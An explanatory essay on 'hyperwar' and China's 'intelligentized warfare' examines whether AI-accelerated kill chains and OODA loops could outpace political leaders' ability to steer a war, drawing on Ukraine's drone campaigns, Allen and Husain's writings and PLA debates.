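# Hyperwar and Intelligentized Warfare: Faster Military Decisions and Whether Political Leaders Can Still Steer a War

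## Decision cycles, kill chains and levels of war

Hyperwar and intelligentized warfare are American and Chinese names for war in which artificial intelligence finds targets, weighs options and directs weapons at a pace that people can barely follow. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, brought the word "hyperwar" into military debate in 2017 to describe conflict so automated that people make almost no decisions. Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, use "intelligentized warfare" for the form of war they expect next, with AI used in sensing, command, weapons and efforts to influence the enemy's thinking. If these writers are right about the pace, a war could change its shape before a cabinet could meet. Ukraine's drone war and the AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran now offer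 some evidence on whether they are right about the pace.

Most of this debate's vocabulary is older than the technology. American officers coined much of it between the 1970s and the 1990s to describe people making decisions under fire, but writers on AI and war often use "speed", "loop" and "decision" to mean several different things at once.

### The OODA loop

John Boyd, a fighter pilot who became a colonel in the US Air Force, described combat as a contest between cycles of four steps, known as the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, explains each step. Commanders observe by taking in information about their own force, the surroundings and the enemy. They orient by using estimates, assumptions and judgement to turn that information into a single mental picture. They decide, either by immediate reaction or through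 a deliberate plan. Then they act, which includes passing on the order, checking that people carry it out and watching what happens. By then the situation has changed, partly because of what they did, and the cycle starts again.

Both sides go through this loop, and in Boyd's theory the side that completes it faster gains a little each time, until the slower side is responding to moves that are already over. *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' tactics manual, illustrates the idea with the air war over Korea. The MiG-15 climbed and accelerated faster than the American F-86 and held a turn better. But the F-86's high-powered hydraulic controls let its pilot switch manoeuvres sooner, and its bubble canopy gave him a better view. American pilots kept changing manoeuvres until the MiG pilots fell behind and often panicked. The manual puts the kill ratio at about ten to one in the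 Americans' favour. Whether whole armies win this way is a harder question, and the answer is disputed.

Boyd considered orientation the most important of the four steps. In *Organic Design*, a briefing quoted at length by Slightly East of New (2014), a website on his ideas, he called it the *Schwerpunkt*, German for the main point of effort, and wrote that it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". His 1995 sketch, according to Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean*, puts orientation at the centre, with genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience and new information all feeding into it. For example, a brigade staff that has spent a year beating off attacks along one road will point its drones at the road, read a column of trucks there as the next assault, and respond as it has rehearsed. If the real attack comes through the forest, faster drones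 will only bring in more pictures of the road. This is why Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* claims that a side with the better picture can hold the initiative against an enemy whose loop is inherently faster.

The 1995 sketch also has an arrow from orientation straight to action, bypassing decision. People already skip deliberate decisions when time is short. A pilot who breaks left at the sight of a missile reacts from years of training, without comparing options. When a machine takes over such a reaction, a model's training data replaces the pilot's experience, and the quality of the reaction depends on how well that data fits the current fight.

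### The kill chain

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The American version began as a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who told a symposium in October 1996 that early in the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), this became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. The six verbs in that title are now the standard list.

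A strike on a gun battery shows how the steps work. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones found the guns. Artillery finished the job* relays a Ukrainian artillery brigade's account of hitting four Russian towed howitzers, with reconnaissance drones correcting the fire despite Russian jamming. In a strike of this kind, the drone crew *finds* what look like guns at the edge of a wood. It *fixes* them by working out their coordinates, and *tracks* them by keeping a camera on the site in case a truck tows them away. In the *targeting* step, someone decides the guns are worth attacking now, picks the weapon and clears it to fire. The gunners *engage*, and the drone crew reports where the shells land so that they can correct their aim. Finally, the crew *assesses* the result, and the gunners fire again if the barrels are still intact.

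None of this requires AI, but AI can enter at six points.

The first step is detection. DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, pools reports and video from many units. Its AI took 2.2 seconds on average to detect enemy equipment, with 70% accuracy, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). That figure does not separate missed equipment from false alarms, but at 70% accuracy a person still has to check the detections.

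Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* describes how a person identifies objects using Vezha, a Ukrainian tool for drone video. The software marks a probable object in the stream. A human then labels it only as specifically as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer" or "unknown", and publishes it to DELTA, where nearby units see it at once. An electronic-warfare team that recognises a transmitter at the same spot can add to the same record, so other units don't have to find the battery again.

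Software can next rank the targets by threat and match each to a weapon in range, for example when five batteries are in view and only two guns are free. DELTA already passes targets to thousands of reconnaissance and attack drones. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, citing The New York Times, reports that the time to plan and carry out a drone strike has fallen to 3–5 minutes.

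AI can also steer the weapon. The Christian Science Monitor reported on software from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics that lets a pilot pick a target through the drone's camera, then uses computer vision to guide the drone towards it. Computer-vision guidance can fail in a way that a human pilot would not. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

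The last step is damage assessment, where software can compare images from before and after a strike. This help is useful because there are so many strikes to assess, with DELTA logging more than 130,000 verified hits in two months of 2025. Some Ukrainian units now routinely use the whole sequence, from detection and AI identification to strike and follow-up, judging by a unit in the Kharkiv sector described in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*.

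*Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the US Air Force's aim of hitting moving targets in under ten minutes. The aim came largely from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles and drove off before American aircraft arrived. Major General Daniel Leaf told the magazine about two training flights. In one, a controller guided British pilots to a target by voice, and they took about ten minutes to find it. In the other, American pilots with a basic data link took less than one. But Leaf said that no data link can produce a nine-minute kill chain if the aircraft is 20 minutes away. Arming the surveillance drone itself avoided this delay because the weapon was already overhead. AI speeds up the handling of information, so it saves much time only where that was the slow part.

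The kill chain and the OODA loop overlap, and writers often treat them as the same thing. Finding, fixing and tracking are forms of observing, targeting is a decision, and engaging is an act. But the kill chain leaves out most of orientation. No step requires anyone to ask whether a target matters to the battle, or whether the enemy left it in view on purpose. A force can therefore speed up its kill chains a great deal without understanding the war any better.

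### Tactical, operational, strategic

Someone at a higher level of command decides whether the battery matters. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* divides war into a hierarchy of levels. Tactics concerns winning engagements and battles. At the operational level, commanders join battles into a campaign, deciding when, where and under what conditions to fight, and when to refuse battle. Strategy focuses directly on the aims of policy. At this level, governments and their senior commanders set goals, assign forces and impose conditions on the use of force.

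Each level of war has its own decision cycle. *Command and Control Theory* notes that many OODA loops run at once in any organisation with more than one decision-maker, "although not necessarily at the same speed". As a rough guide, a tactical cycle takes seconds to hours, an operational cycle takes days to weeks, and a strategic cycle takes weeks to months, though a government in a crisis may have to decide overnight.

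Ukraine's drone campaign in early 2026 ran at more than one of these speeds. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2026) reports a 19 March assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, that Ukrainian drone units had shifted their strikes from Russian infantry to artillery, logistics and drone operators, and had "likely" disrupted Russia's preparations for a spring and summer offensive. A single strike can take minutes. Shifting the campaign from one class of target to another is an operational choice, and if the institute is right, its effect built up over the first eleven weeks of the year. Damage to an offensive still in preparation is hard to measure.

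The 1999 war over Kosovo shows how much decision times can differ between the political and tactical levels. More than a dozen NATO governments had a vote on possible targets, and approval took an average of 14 days for each one, according to *Compressing the Kill Chain*. The data link in Leaf's comparison of two training flights saved about nine minutes, less than a twentieth of one per cent of that time. Leaf's remedy was to settle as much as possible before take-off, with a cleared list of targets and rules for when pilots may fire. That works, but the governments decide earlier rather than faster, and the pilot acts on a permission that may be days or weeks old. Much of the later argument about AI and political control is about such standing permissions.

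The levels of war can overlap. *Warfighting* observes that in a nuclear war, choosing the direction of the war and choosing how to use the weapons are "essentially one and the same". A small-unit leader on a peacekeeping mission may also take a tactical step with strategic consequences. Fast action at a lower level can also spoil a slow plan at a higher one. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* notes that Ukrainian forces routinely mine the likely routes of an attack while the enemy is still assembling for it.

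### Speed and tempo

Speed is how quickly a force completes one action. Tempo is the rate at which it carries out effective actions over time, relative to its opponent. The US Army defines tempo as the "speed and rhythm" of operations "with respect to the enemy", as quoted in The Company Leader's *Understanding the Tempo of Reconnaissance* (2019). For example, one battery might need four minutes for a strike and have shells for five strikes a day, while its opponent needs twenty minutes and has shells for thirty. The first battery is faster, but the opponent has the higher tempo, provided the opponent's targets are worth hitting.

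*Being Faster* gives many mundane examples of speed. A tank battalion that refuels in two hours is faster than one that takes three, however fast the tanks can drive, and a staff that plans in an hour is faster than one that takes a day. In the Falklands in 1982, British troops moved slowly over rough ground in bad weather, carrying much of their equipment on their backs, but they still had the advantage in speed because the Argentines hardly moved once they had taken up their positions. The manual also stresses that waiting can be right. Defenders often counterattack too soon and only push the enemy back, when waiting a little longer would have let them cut the attackers off.

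*Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from NATO's study centre for command and control (C2COE), assigns speed to the sensor and the shooter, and tempo to the operational and strategic levels, where "compressing the decision itself changes nothing". The Marines, however, also treat tempo as a weapon for companies and battalions. "Nothing" is a strong word too, since a staff that plans in an hour has a real advantage over one that needs a day. Still, a corps commander who orders an attack in ten seconds instead of ten hours has to wait for fuel, bridges and ammunition.

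### Who decides: in, on and out of the loop

The term "military AI" often covers two kinds of system. A decision-support system gathers data and recommends targets or plans for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that critics should always name the kind of system they mean, because an objection to one often does not apply to another. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. They serve mainly the first three steps of the OODA loop, by sorting raw intelligence, assembling it into a picture and ranking possible courses of action, and leave the act itself to others.

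NORDA-type steering software falls between the two. A pilot chose the target and the machine only carried out that choice, so the drone is not autonomous in the sense used here. But the Lancet that swerved into the debris hit something no person had picked.

A second set of terms describes the person's role in an attack. Someone *in* the loop must approve each attack. Someone *on* the loop can watch and stop an attack but need not approve it, and someone *out* of the loop can do neither. In the gun battery, an officer who clears each fire mission is in the loop. If software assigns drones to guns and the officer can only cancel, the officer is on the loop. If a crew sends a drone to a patch of forest with instructions to attack anything that looks like a howitzer, and has no link to call it back, the crew is out of the loop. Some commanders have wanted for years to move from in the loop to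 on it. NATO C2COE's *Seminar Read Ahead* (2020) quotes NATO's air commander, General Harrigian, on future operations with humans "on-the-loop" instead of in it.

A person with a formal place in the loop may still give a decision little thought. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustration by a group that tracks civilian harm, follows a fictional analyst whose software has scored a man seven out of ten for membership of the enemy army, just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to check social media posts, phone contacts and camera sightings, some of them in a machine translation that he cannot verify. He runs out of time, skips the rest and confirms the score. The story is fictional and its makers oppose the practice it depicts, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. It does illustrate how automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's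 recommendation without enough checking, can work.

### Political steering

The loop in these phrases covers a single strike, and political leaders are rarely in it, though they may still control the war. Political steering is their ability to start, limit, redirect, pause or stop the use of force in time for the order to matter. A president doesn't need to approve targets to have that ability, and can lose it even when a conscientious officer approves every target.

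Decisions about a strike, a campaign and a whole war take different amounts of time, so shortening the decision cycle at one level does not necessarily shorten it at the others. Fast strikes could still change the course of a war before a government has finished one cycle of its own. The levels could also merge, as they do in nuclear war, so that a tactical reaction settles a strategic matter. Political leaders' ability to steer a war therefore depends on whether combat between AI-directed forces changes its course faster than they can learn of the change, decide what to do about it and have their order take effect.

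## Hyperwar: Allen and Husain's claim that human decisions will drop out

In "On Hyperwar" (2017), an article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, Allen and Husain defined hyperwar as a type of conflict in which human decision making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that a force can respond almost at once. The word dates back at least to the Second World War, when it meant war in several theatres at the same time, according to MeriTalk's *Does U.S. Have the AI Smarts for the Coming Hyperwar?* (2018). Allen and Husain knew of that use and gave the word a new meaning, taking "hyper" in its Greek sense of "over" or "above". The speed that comes from automating decisions sets their hyperwar apart, as does "concurrency", by which they mean many units acting together at the same moment.

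### "Almost entirely absent" or "minimized"

Just before that definition, the same article contains a weaker claim, that AI will bring "the minimization of human decision making" in most of the processes of war, with people giving broad instructions while machines plan, carry out and adapt. The difference matters because a general who sets the aims for tomorrow's fighting and leaves the rest to software makes very few of that day's decisions, but they may be the most important ones.

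Later versions alternate between the two claims. The extract from the 2018 book *Hyperwar* that Husain and Allen published in the magazine *Force* repeats both passages nearly word for word. In a second article for the U.S. Naval Institute, also from 2018, they added that hyperwar is "not defined by autonomous weapons alone", because much of its speed comes from AI that analyses intelligence and advises commanders. AFCEA's *Hyperwar Is Coming Faster Than You Think* (2018), a report on a defence conference where Husain spoke, has the loosest version, "combat waged under the influence of AI", which would cover combat by any army that uses image-recognition software.

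Allen changed his definition of hyperwar in 2020, in an interview about *Turning Point*, the AI policy book he wrote with Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In the interview, Brookings' *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020), he described hyperwar as conflict so fast that a human in the loop slows their side down and puts it at a disadvantage. This definition still allows people to be in the loop. He also described a commander picked out early in their career and trained to be comfortable accepting a machine's proposed course of action at great speed. Husain, in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, his 2021 article for the US military journal *PRISM*, wrote of "eventually minimizing human control over most decisions". A month later, in *AI Will Change War*, a summary of a talk they gave to a Pentagon programme, Allen and Husain (2021)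 again described a loop that takes "near zero" time.

These versions are easiest to reconcile if they apply to different levels of war. In their 2017 article, Allen and Husain expect the tactical cycle to shrink to fractions of a second, but at the operational and strategic levels they describe human commanders who see more and act sooner. In August 2017, Husain told Fifth Domain, a cybersecurity news outlet, that commanders would still supply the intent, people would choose whether to start hostilities, and pulling the trigger might need a human for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. He also warned that giving up human control too soon would put safety at risk.

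This reading doesn't fit everything they wrote. In the 2017 article, Allen and Husain also promise a practically infinite supply of "tactical, operational, and strategic decision making" by machines. If machines took over strategic decisions, political leaders could no longer steer a war, but Allen and Husain never argue for that in any detail. Other military writers have nonetheless repeated the strong wording. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes human decision making as "almost entirely absent" and treats the compression of the loop as inevitable.

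### How a small force is supposed to win

The argument starts from the many OODA loops that run at once in any army. Husain describes small loops inside larger ones, each filtering information and passing on the result.

Allen and Husain then claim that machines can do each step faster and without getting tired. As an example of observation, Husain cites software that reads chest X-rays better than Stanford radiologists. They also stress that software can be copied. A human pilot needs years of training, but once one machine has learned to fly a mission, every other machine of its type can load the same skill, and the skill isn't lost when an aircraft is.

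Software that gives the orders can also coordinate a large group of sensors and weapons, so that they mass at one point, strike and scatter before the enemy has worked out what is happening. Allen and Husain conclude that a small force directed by AI can beat a much larger one that decides more slowly.

The idea that a smaller force can win by concentrating is old. Suppose a defender spreads 1,000 drones evenly over 20 sectors and an attacker has only 150. If the attacker sends all 150 to one sector, it outnumbers the 50 defending drones there three to one, though it is outnumbered almost seven to one overall. If it wins and leaves before the neighbouring sectors can send help, it can repeat the attack elsewhere. In 2017 Allen and Husain wrote that a smaller force "usually" prevails under such conditions. In 2021 Husain wrote that it could "always" outmanoeuvre and outmass a much larger conventional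 force at the critical points.

The argument's weakness is that it assumes a slow defender. If AI also controls the defender's drones, reinforcements set off from the next sector as soon as the attacker starts to gather, and 1,000 drones are again much better than 150. The side that automates first therefore gains an advantage that shrinks as the other side catches up. America's near-peer opponents are already investing heavily in these systems, Allen and Husain write, so the advantage may be brief in the wars that worry them most. They do conclude that the United States should adopt the systems early. Past wars offer evidence on a separate question, whether being faster wins wars even against a slower enemy.

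Some of Husain's evidence is about price. He compares an American attack helicopter, which costs $100–125 million, carries 8 to 16 anti-tank missiles and can stay over the battlefield for about two and a half hours, with the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drone, which costs about $2 million, carries two missiles and stays up for 24 hours. The price of one helicopter would buy at least fifty drones with a hundred missiles between them. This is a good argument for buying cheap drones, but people fly the TB2 by remote control, and the argument would hold even if they always did. Husain also writes that most of the scenarios in *Hyperwar* have "already come to pass", and gives the drone attack on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq as an example. Because an oil facility doesn't move, planners can choose the aim points days ahead, so we can learn little from the attack about machines making decisions in the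 middle of a fight.

### A battlefield divided into cells

Husain's most detailed example of machine decision making begins with a tool that military planners already use, the correlation of forces. Planners score the fighting power of each unit, add up the scores for each side and compare the totals to predict who would win. Husain proposes dividing the battlefield into a grid and doing this separately for each cell, over a short period. Each cell's totals include every weapon that can affect it within that period. In ten minutes, a tank driving at 30 km/h can reach targets about 5 km away, plus the range of its gun, while a hypersonic missile can reach targets hundreds of kilometres away, so the missile counts in many more cells.

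For example, suppose one side has a total strength of 7 and the other 11. Based on those totals, the weaker side should avoid a fight. But if it has 4 against 2 in one cell and 3 against 9 in another, it has a two-to-one advantage in the first cell for the next ten minutes. Husain's AI would use sensors to identify what is in every cell, calculate the ratios, and look for the plan in which the smallest force does the most damage and takes the fewest losses. It would repeat this as the forces moved. It could also play this game against itself millions of times to learn better ways of calculating the ratios. Husain writes that no human commander could even process thousands of such ratios as they changed.

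He is right about the calculation, but a person can make the decision without doing the calculation. Software could work out the ratios and show a commander the best three plans every ten minutes. That would be a decision-support system, with the commander in the loop. Whether the commander would lose the battle by taking thirty seconds to choose depends on how fast the cells change.

The plan also depends on accurate numbers. A cell with two visible tanks and eight hidden ones looks like an easy win, and an enemy who knows about the grid has good reason to fill it with decoys. The AI learns the rules of the simulation by playing against itself, so an error in the simulated value of a tank carries over into its plan.

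Husain calls this a "strategic" AI, but the aim he gives it is to destroy as much as possible at the lowest cost. A government may instead want to hold a worthless town until ceasefire talks open, or to spare an easy target that is too close to a neighbour's border. Someone has to put those wishes into the software before the fight and change them when the government changes its mind.

### What the AlphaDogfight trial showed

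Husain's example for the last step of the loop, action, is AlphaDogfight, a competition that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in 2020. Companies entered AI programs that fought in an F-16 simulator, and the winning program, from Heron Systems, fought a human F-16 pilot in the final. Husain calls the result "a landslide" and gives the score as 5–1. The score usually reported is 5–0, which would support his case slightly better.

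The trial is good evidence that software can beat a trained pilot at choosing manoeuvres in a fast contest with fixed rules and an obvious winner. Boyd's theory should work best in this kind of fight, since both aircraft are already close together and an opponent can exploit a slow reaction within seconds.

The trial doesn't show how the software would do with real sensors. A simulator can give a program the exact position of the other aircraft, while a real fighter has to work it out from radar and cameras that the enemy is trying to fool. Nobody in the simulator had to decide whether the other aircraft was hostile, or whether it was worth starting a war over. The simulator also helped the human in some ways, because he didn't feel the forces of a tight turn, and a real aircraft with no pilot on board could turn harder than he could bear. Husain mentions the dispute over whether the rules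 were fair but sets it aside with the remark that "AI eventually wins". He may well be right about dogfights, but a duel is one of thousands of loops in his account of war, and the trial began after someone had decided to send the aircraft and they had arrived.

### Network-centric warfare, mosaic warfare and joint command and control

Hyperwar is easy to confuse with three other American ideas. The oldest is network-centric warfare, from the 1990s. In 1999 the Christian Science Monitor described it as an effort to give everyone from private to general the same view of events, so that American forces could get through the OODA loop faster than the enemy and effectively paralyse him. Smith, in *Network-Centric Warfare*, listed the same promises, a common picture and greater "speed of command", but complained that they still left people asking what the idea actually was. The goal sounds like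 Allen and Husain's, but network-centric warfare speeds people up by giving them more information, while hyperwar takes most decisions away from them.

Mosaic warfare is DARPA's idea for how to build a force. Instead of relying on a few very expensive ships and aircraft, the military would have many smaller units that commanders could combine in different ways, like tiles, and replace when lost. AI could help put the combinations together, which is why the American Security Project's *Hyperwar* presents mosaic warfare as one way a hyperwar might work. But a mosaic force could also have a human approve every shot, although it would be slower.

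The Pentagon's joint command-and-control programme, JADC2, mainly aims to link the sensors and weapons of all the US services, so that a satellite that spots a missile launcher can pass the target to an army battery or a navy ship. It is the closest descendant of network-centric warfare. A force would need something like it to fight a hyperwar, but either an officer or a program could still choose which battery fires.

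Others have described much the same future as Allen and Husain under different names. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, called it "algorithmic warfare" and expected it to dominate wars between great powers in 20 to 25 years. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that war could become too fast for people to manage, though this "might take several decades". He compared this prospect to the "battlefield singularity" that some Chinese scholars write about.

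### A ship's gun and an approved strike

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American warships use as a last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode it picks out targets, assesses the threat they pose and fires. American Security Project counts the crew as on the loop because they can intervene, but nobody approves the shot. In a literal sense, human decision making is almost entirely absent from this loop, yet nobody thought a new kind of war had begun when the Phalanx went to sea around 1980. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that many drones and other weapons now also have fully automated modes.

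Allen and Husain could reasonably reply that their definition applies to whole conflicts, not to a single gun. But then whether a war counts as hyperwar depends on how many of its decisions machines make, and they give no threshold.

Allen and Husain's 2017 U.S. Naval Institute article illustrates the difficulty with their claim in a fictional attack on an American destroyer in May 2027. The ship's software defeats a cyber attack within microseconds, warns the fleet and calls the crew to battle stations within ten seconds. The captain then launches the defensive drones, and the weapons officer releases the close-in guns. The drones fight on their own after that, and the battle is over in minutes. The captain, who in the story is the first American commander to fight in a hyperwar, reflects that nearly every point that needed a human decision had put the ship at risk. But he made the most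 important decision in the battle. His superiors had also made one earlier when, seeing the threat rise, they gave him wide authority to engage attackers, the kind of standing permission that NATO pilots had over Kosovo.

A strike is harder to classify when software picks the target and a human approves it. In Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, AI searches drone video for targets and people decide what to do about them. Under the 2017 definition this isn't hyperwar, because a human makes every decision. It could be under the 2018 article, which attributes much of hyperwar's speed to AI analysis and advice. Under Allen's 2020 definition, it depends on whether waiting for the human would lose the fight.

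None of these definitions accounts for automation bias. Allen's ideal commander, trained to accept a machine's proposals quickly, might approve forty targets in an hour and refuse none. Human decisions would not clearly be "absent" in that case, but it would be hard to say what they had contributed. A better test would be whether the person had enough time and information to say no, and whether a refusal would have changed anything. Johnson (2022), writing about automating the OODA loop, argues that the spread of AI makes human involvement more important at every level of command, because the consequences can be strategic. If he is right, it is a mistake to train commanders mainly to keep up with the machine.

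### An argument from people who sell AI

When they wrote "On Hyperwar", Husain was the founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, an AI company, and Allen sat on its board, as their author biographies disclosed. The company's imprint, SparkCognition Press, published the book *Hyperwar*. In Defense One's *A Great Change is Coming* (2020), Husain called on the Pentagon to integrate AI into everything it has. He ends his *PRISM* article by recommending faster funding for smaller, innovative companies and more AI in upgrades to existing weapons.

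Allen had also commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, so his views about war need not have come from his ties to a software company. But the two men's interest in SparkCognition matters when the evidence comes from the company itself. In *PRISM*, Husain reports that SparkCognition's AI did "amazingly well" in simulated air-defence battles with several aircraft, but he gives no figures, doesn't identify the opponent and cites no published test. His account should count for much less than AlphaDogfight, which an outside agency ran in public.

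### Deciding faster and acting faster

Husain told Fifth Domain that hyperwar means shrinking the OODA cycle "to nothingness". But the cycle includes acting as well as deciding, and General Leaf's objection to data links, that the aircraft may still be 20 minutes away, also applies to AI. If deciding takes a time *d* and acting takes a time *a*, removing the decision makes the cycle at most (*d* + *a*)/*a* times as fast. If approving a strike takes ten minutes and flying there takes twenty, an AI that decided instantly would cut the cycle from thirty minutes to twenty, making it one and a half times as fast. If the aircraft is two hours away, the same AI would save less than a tenth of the time. When a missile is closing on a ship, the crew might need ten seconds to decide and the gun five to hit it, so automating the decision would make the response three times as fast and may save the ship.

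Allen and Husain also address action. Their robots need only energy and ammunition, not food or medical evacuation, so a larger share of the force can fight. In the Brookings interview, Allen described an aircraft that detects a failing part in flight and radios ahead, so that mechanics are waiting with the replacement and the right page of the manual when it lands. These gains in tempo are real, but they don't make the drones fly faster or produce more shells, and those physical limits may matter more in a long war.

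Allen and Husain's argument is strongest where acting takes almost no time, as in cyber attacks, jamming, and the last seconds of missile defence. In their destroyer story, the fight takes minutes because the swarm is already close to the ship when the story starts. Bringing it there might have taken days, giving a government time to notice.

American Security Project expects machines to take over tactical decisions and people to keep the strategic ones, which surely include ending a war. When Fifth Domain asked Husain what part people would play in decisions to start and end a war, he answered that humans would choose whether to initiate hostilities, but he did not say who would end them. In their 2018 article, he and Allen worried that leaders would find some campaigns easier to justify once the losses were mostly machines. They also asked whether the consequences would always remain contained,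 but left the question open.

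## Intelligentized warfare in Chinese military writing

More than a year before Allen and Husain published "On Hyperwar", a writer at a Chinese army college predicted combat too fast for human commanders. His prediction was part of a much larger discussion. The Chinese leadership is modernising the PLA in stages and expects the latest stage to lead to intelligentized warfare. Chinese writers set out several aims for this kind of warfare, and fast decisions are only one of them.

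### Three overlapping stages

The stages are mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Artillery can illustrate how they differ. A mechanized army tows its howitzers behind trucks and relies on having more guns, fuel and shells than the enemy. An informatized army links the same guns to drones and satellites, so an officer in a command post can see a target and send its coordinates to a battery within minutes. In an intelligentized army, software would spot the target, choose the battery and perhaps predict where the enemy's trucks will go next.

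Some Chinese theorists treat this progression as a law of history. Li Minghai, of the PLA's National Defense University, argues that people fight the way they produce things, according to *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), a survey of PLA writing by a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Farming societies fought with swords and spears, and industrial societies with tanks and aircraft. Information industries brought informatized war, and Li expects intelligentized war once AI does the calculating that human brains used to do. The theory makes intelligentized war look inevitable, and it is also a good argument for funding, because on this view an army that misses a stage will lose to one that doesn't.

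The stages overlap in practice. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, told its 19th Congress in October 2017 that the PLA should basically complete mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020. He also called for faster intelligentization in that speech, as Bresnick (2024) recounts in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A brigade could therefore be receiving its first modern armoured vehicles while its staff tries out planning software. But the later stages depend on the earlier ones, because software that assigns targets to batteries is of little use if the batteries have no data link.

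PLA writers disagree about how sharply intelligentized warfare will break from informatized warfare. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the Army Infantry College, call it the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Shijiang and his co-authors compare its arrival to that of gunpowder and the steam engine. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, argues that the new warfare will still be informatized because AI is a kind of information technology, but that it could change war as much as nuclear weapons did if the technology develops far enough. Iida thinks these writers differ mainly in their forecasts of AI. If AI remains an assistant, informatized war will continue with better tools, but if it comes to match human judgement, commanders will face something new.

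### What the official texts commit China to

The Chinese government used the term in its defence white paper of July 2019. The English version says that war is evolving towards informatized warfare and that intelligent warfare is "on the horizon". *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020), an article by a retired US Navy intelligence officer, argues that this translation is misleading. According to the article, the Chinese text says that informatized warfare is itself evolving and that there are signs of intelligentized warfare emerging. The Chinese wording fits the idea that one stage grows out of the other.

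Dahm also found a precedent in the 2002 white paper, in which the government announced, without much detail, that war was developing towards informatization. Officers then argued about what this meant, and their debate produced the doctrine of informatized warfare. Dahm expected the 2019 sentence to have a similar effect. If he is right, the 2019 white paper opened a debate about intelligentized warfare without settling much.

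Later official texts repeat the goal. The 14th Five-Year Plan called for faster "integrated development" of all three stages. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee repeated that demand in its aims for the next five-year plan, in a passage that also insisted on the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces. Neither text explains how an intelligentized force would fight.

The *Science of Military Strategy*, published by the PLA's National Defense University in 2020, goes further. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) reports that the book presents intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict and treats AI, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations as essential. Mayer calls this a decisive turn in doctrine, which is too strong, because a textbook isn't an order to the army. The university teaches officers, so the book is good evidence of what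 the PLA wants them to learn. Four years after it came out, Bresnick still found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and he describes the official definitions as deliberately vague.

Essays by individual officers fill this gap, and foreign readers can easily mistake them for doctrine. The *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, has a "Military Forum" page where officers propose ideas and contradict one another. Dahm says that publication there implies the tacit endorsement of the military establishment but is far from authoritative guidance. An essay predicting armies of robots therefore shows that the idea is acceptable in print, but not that anyone has ordered the robots. CSET warned in an earlier study of Chinese military writing that high-level official plans are also poor indicators of what an army develops.

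### What Chinese writers expect

Several of the essays concern command. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors describe today's command software as a tool outside the commander's brain that collects and passes on information. They expect it to give way to a "command brain" in which people and machines reach decisions together. Li Minghai imagines a "cloud brain" that links scattered units and can quickly rebuild itself after a cyberattack. People would make the decisions that require some artistry, and machines would process the data. He expects that if neural networks advance far enough, AI could make strategic decisions with no human involvement.

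Many of these writers also expect unmanned forces to do most of the fighting. Li Fenglei, who works for a state aerospace company, calls this "machine-led warfare", in which people withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command the campaign while machines handle the tactical fighting. Other articles propose tiny drones for assassinating enemy leaders or photographing the inside of command posts. One concept from January 2020, "dormant assault warfare", would place autonomous weapons near important targets, where they would stay dormant until activated.

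Chinese companies already sell weapons labeled "autonomous" or "intelligentized." Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that weapons described or advertised this way had so far built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that it was hard to judge how sophisticated they were. The label "intelligentized" is therefore weak evidence of how autonomously a weapon operates.

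In Dahm's account, the most distinctive Chinese idea is the PLA's plan to fight what it calls a system-of-systems confrontation. The PLA would first try to bring down the networks that connect the enemy's sensors, headquarters and weapons, using physical attacks and other means such as cyberattacks. It would then destroy the isolated units one at a time with precise long-range fire. Modern military networks are so complicated, the argument goes, that only AI could work out in real time which parts to attack. If the first step succeeds, the PLA may not need to destroy enemy forces on a large scale.

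An air-defence network might have twenty missile batteries and three radars that supply most of their targets. Destroying the batteries one by one would take twenty hard fights. Software that detects how much the batteries depend on the radars, or on the one relay station that carries the radar picture, can suggest a much shorter list of targets. The plan may fail if the defender has a spare relay, or if the batteries can fight with their own radars. Success depends on how well the attacker understands a network that the defender is trying to hide.

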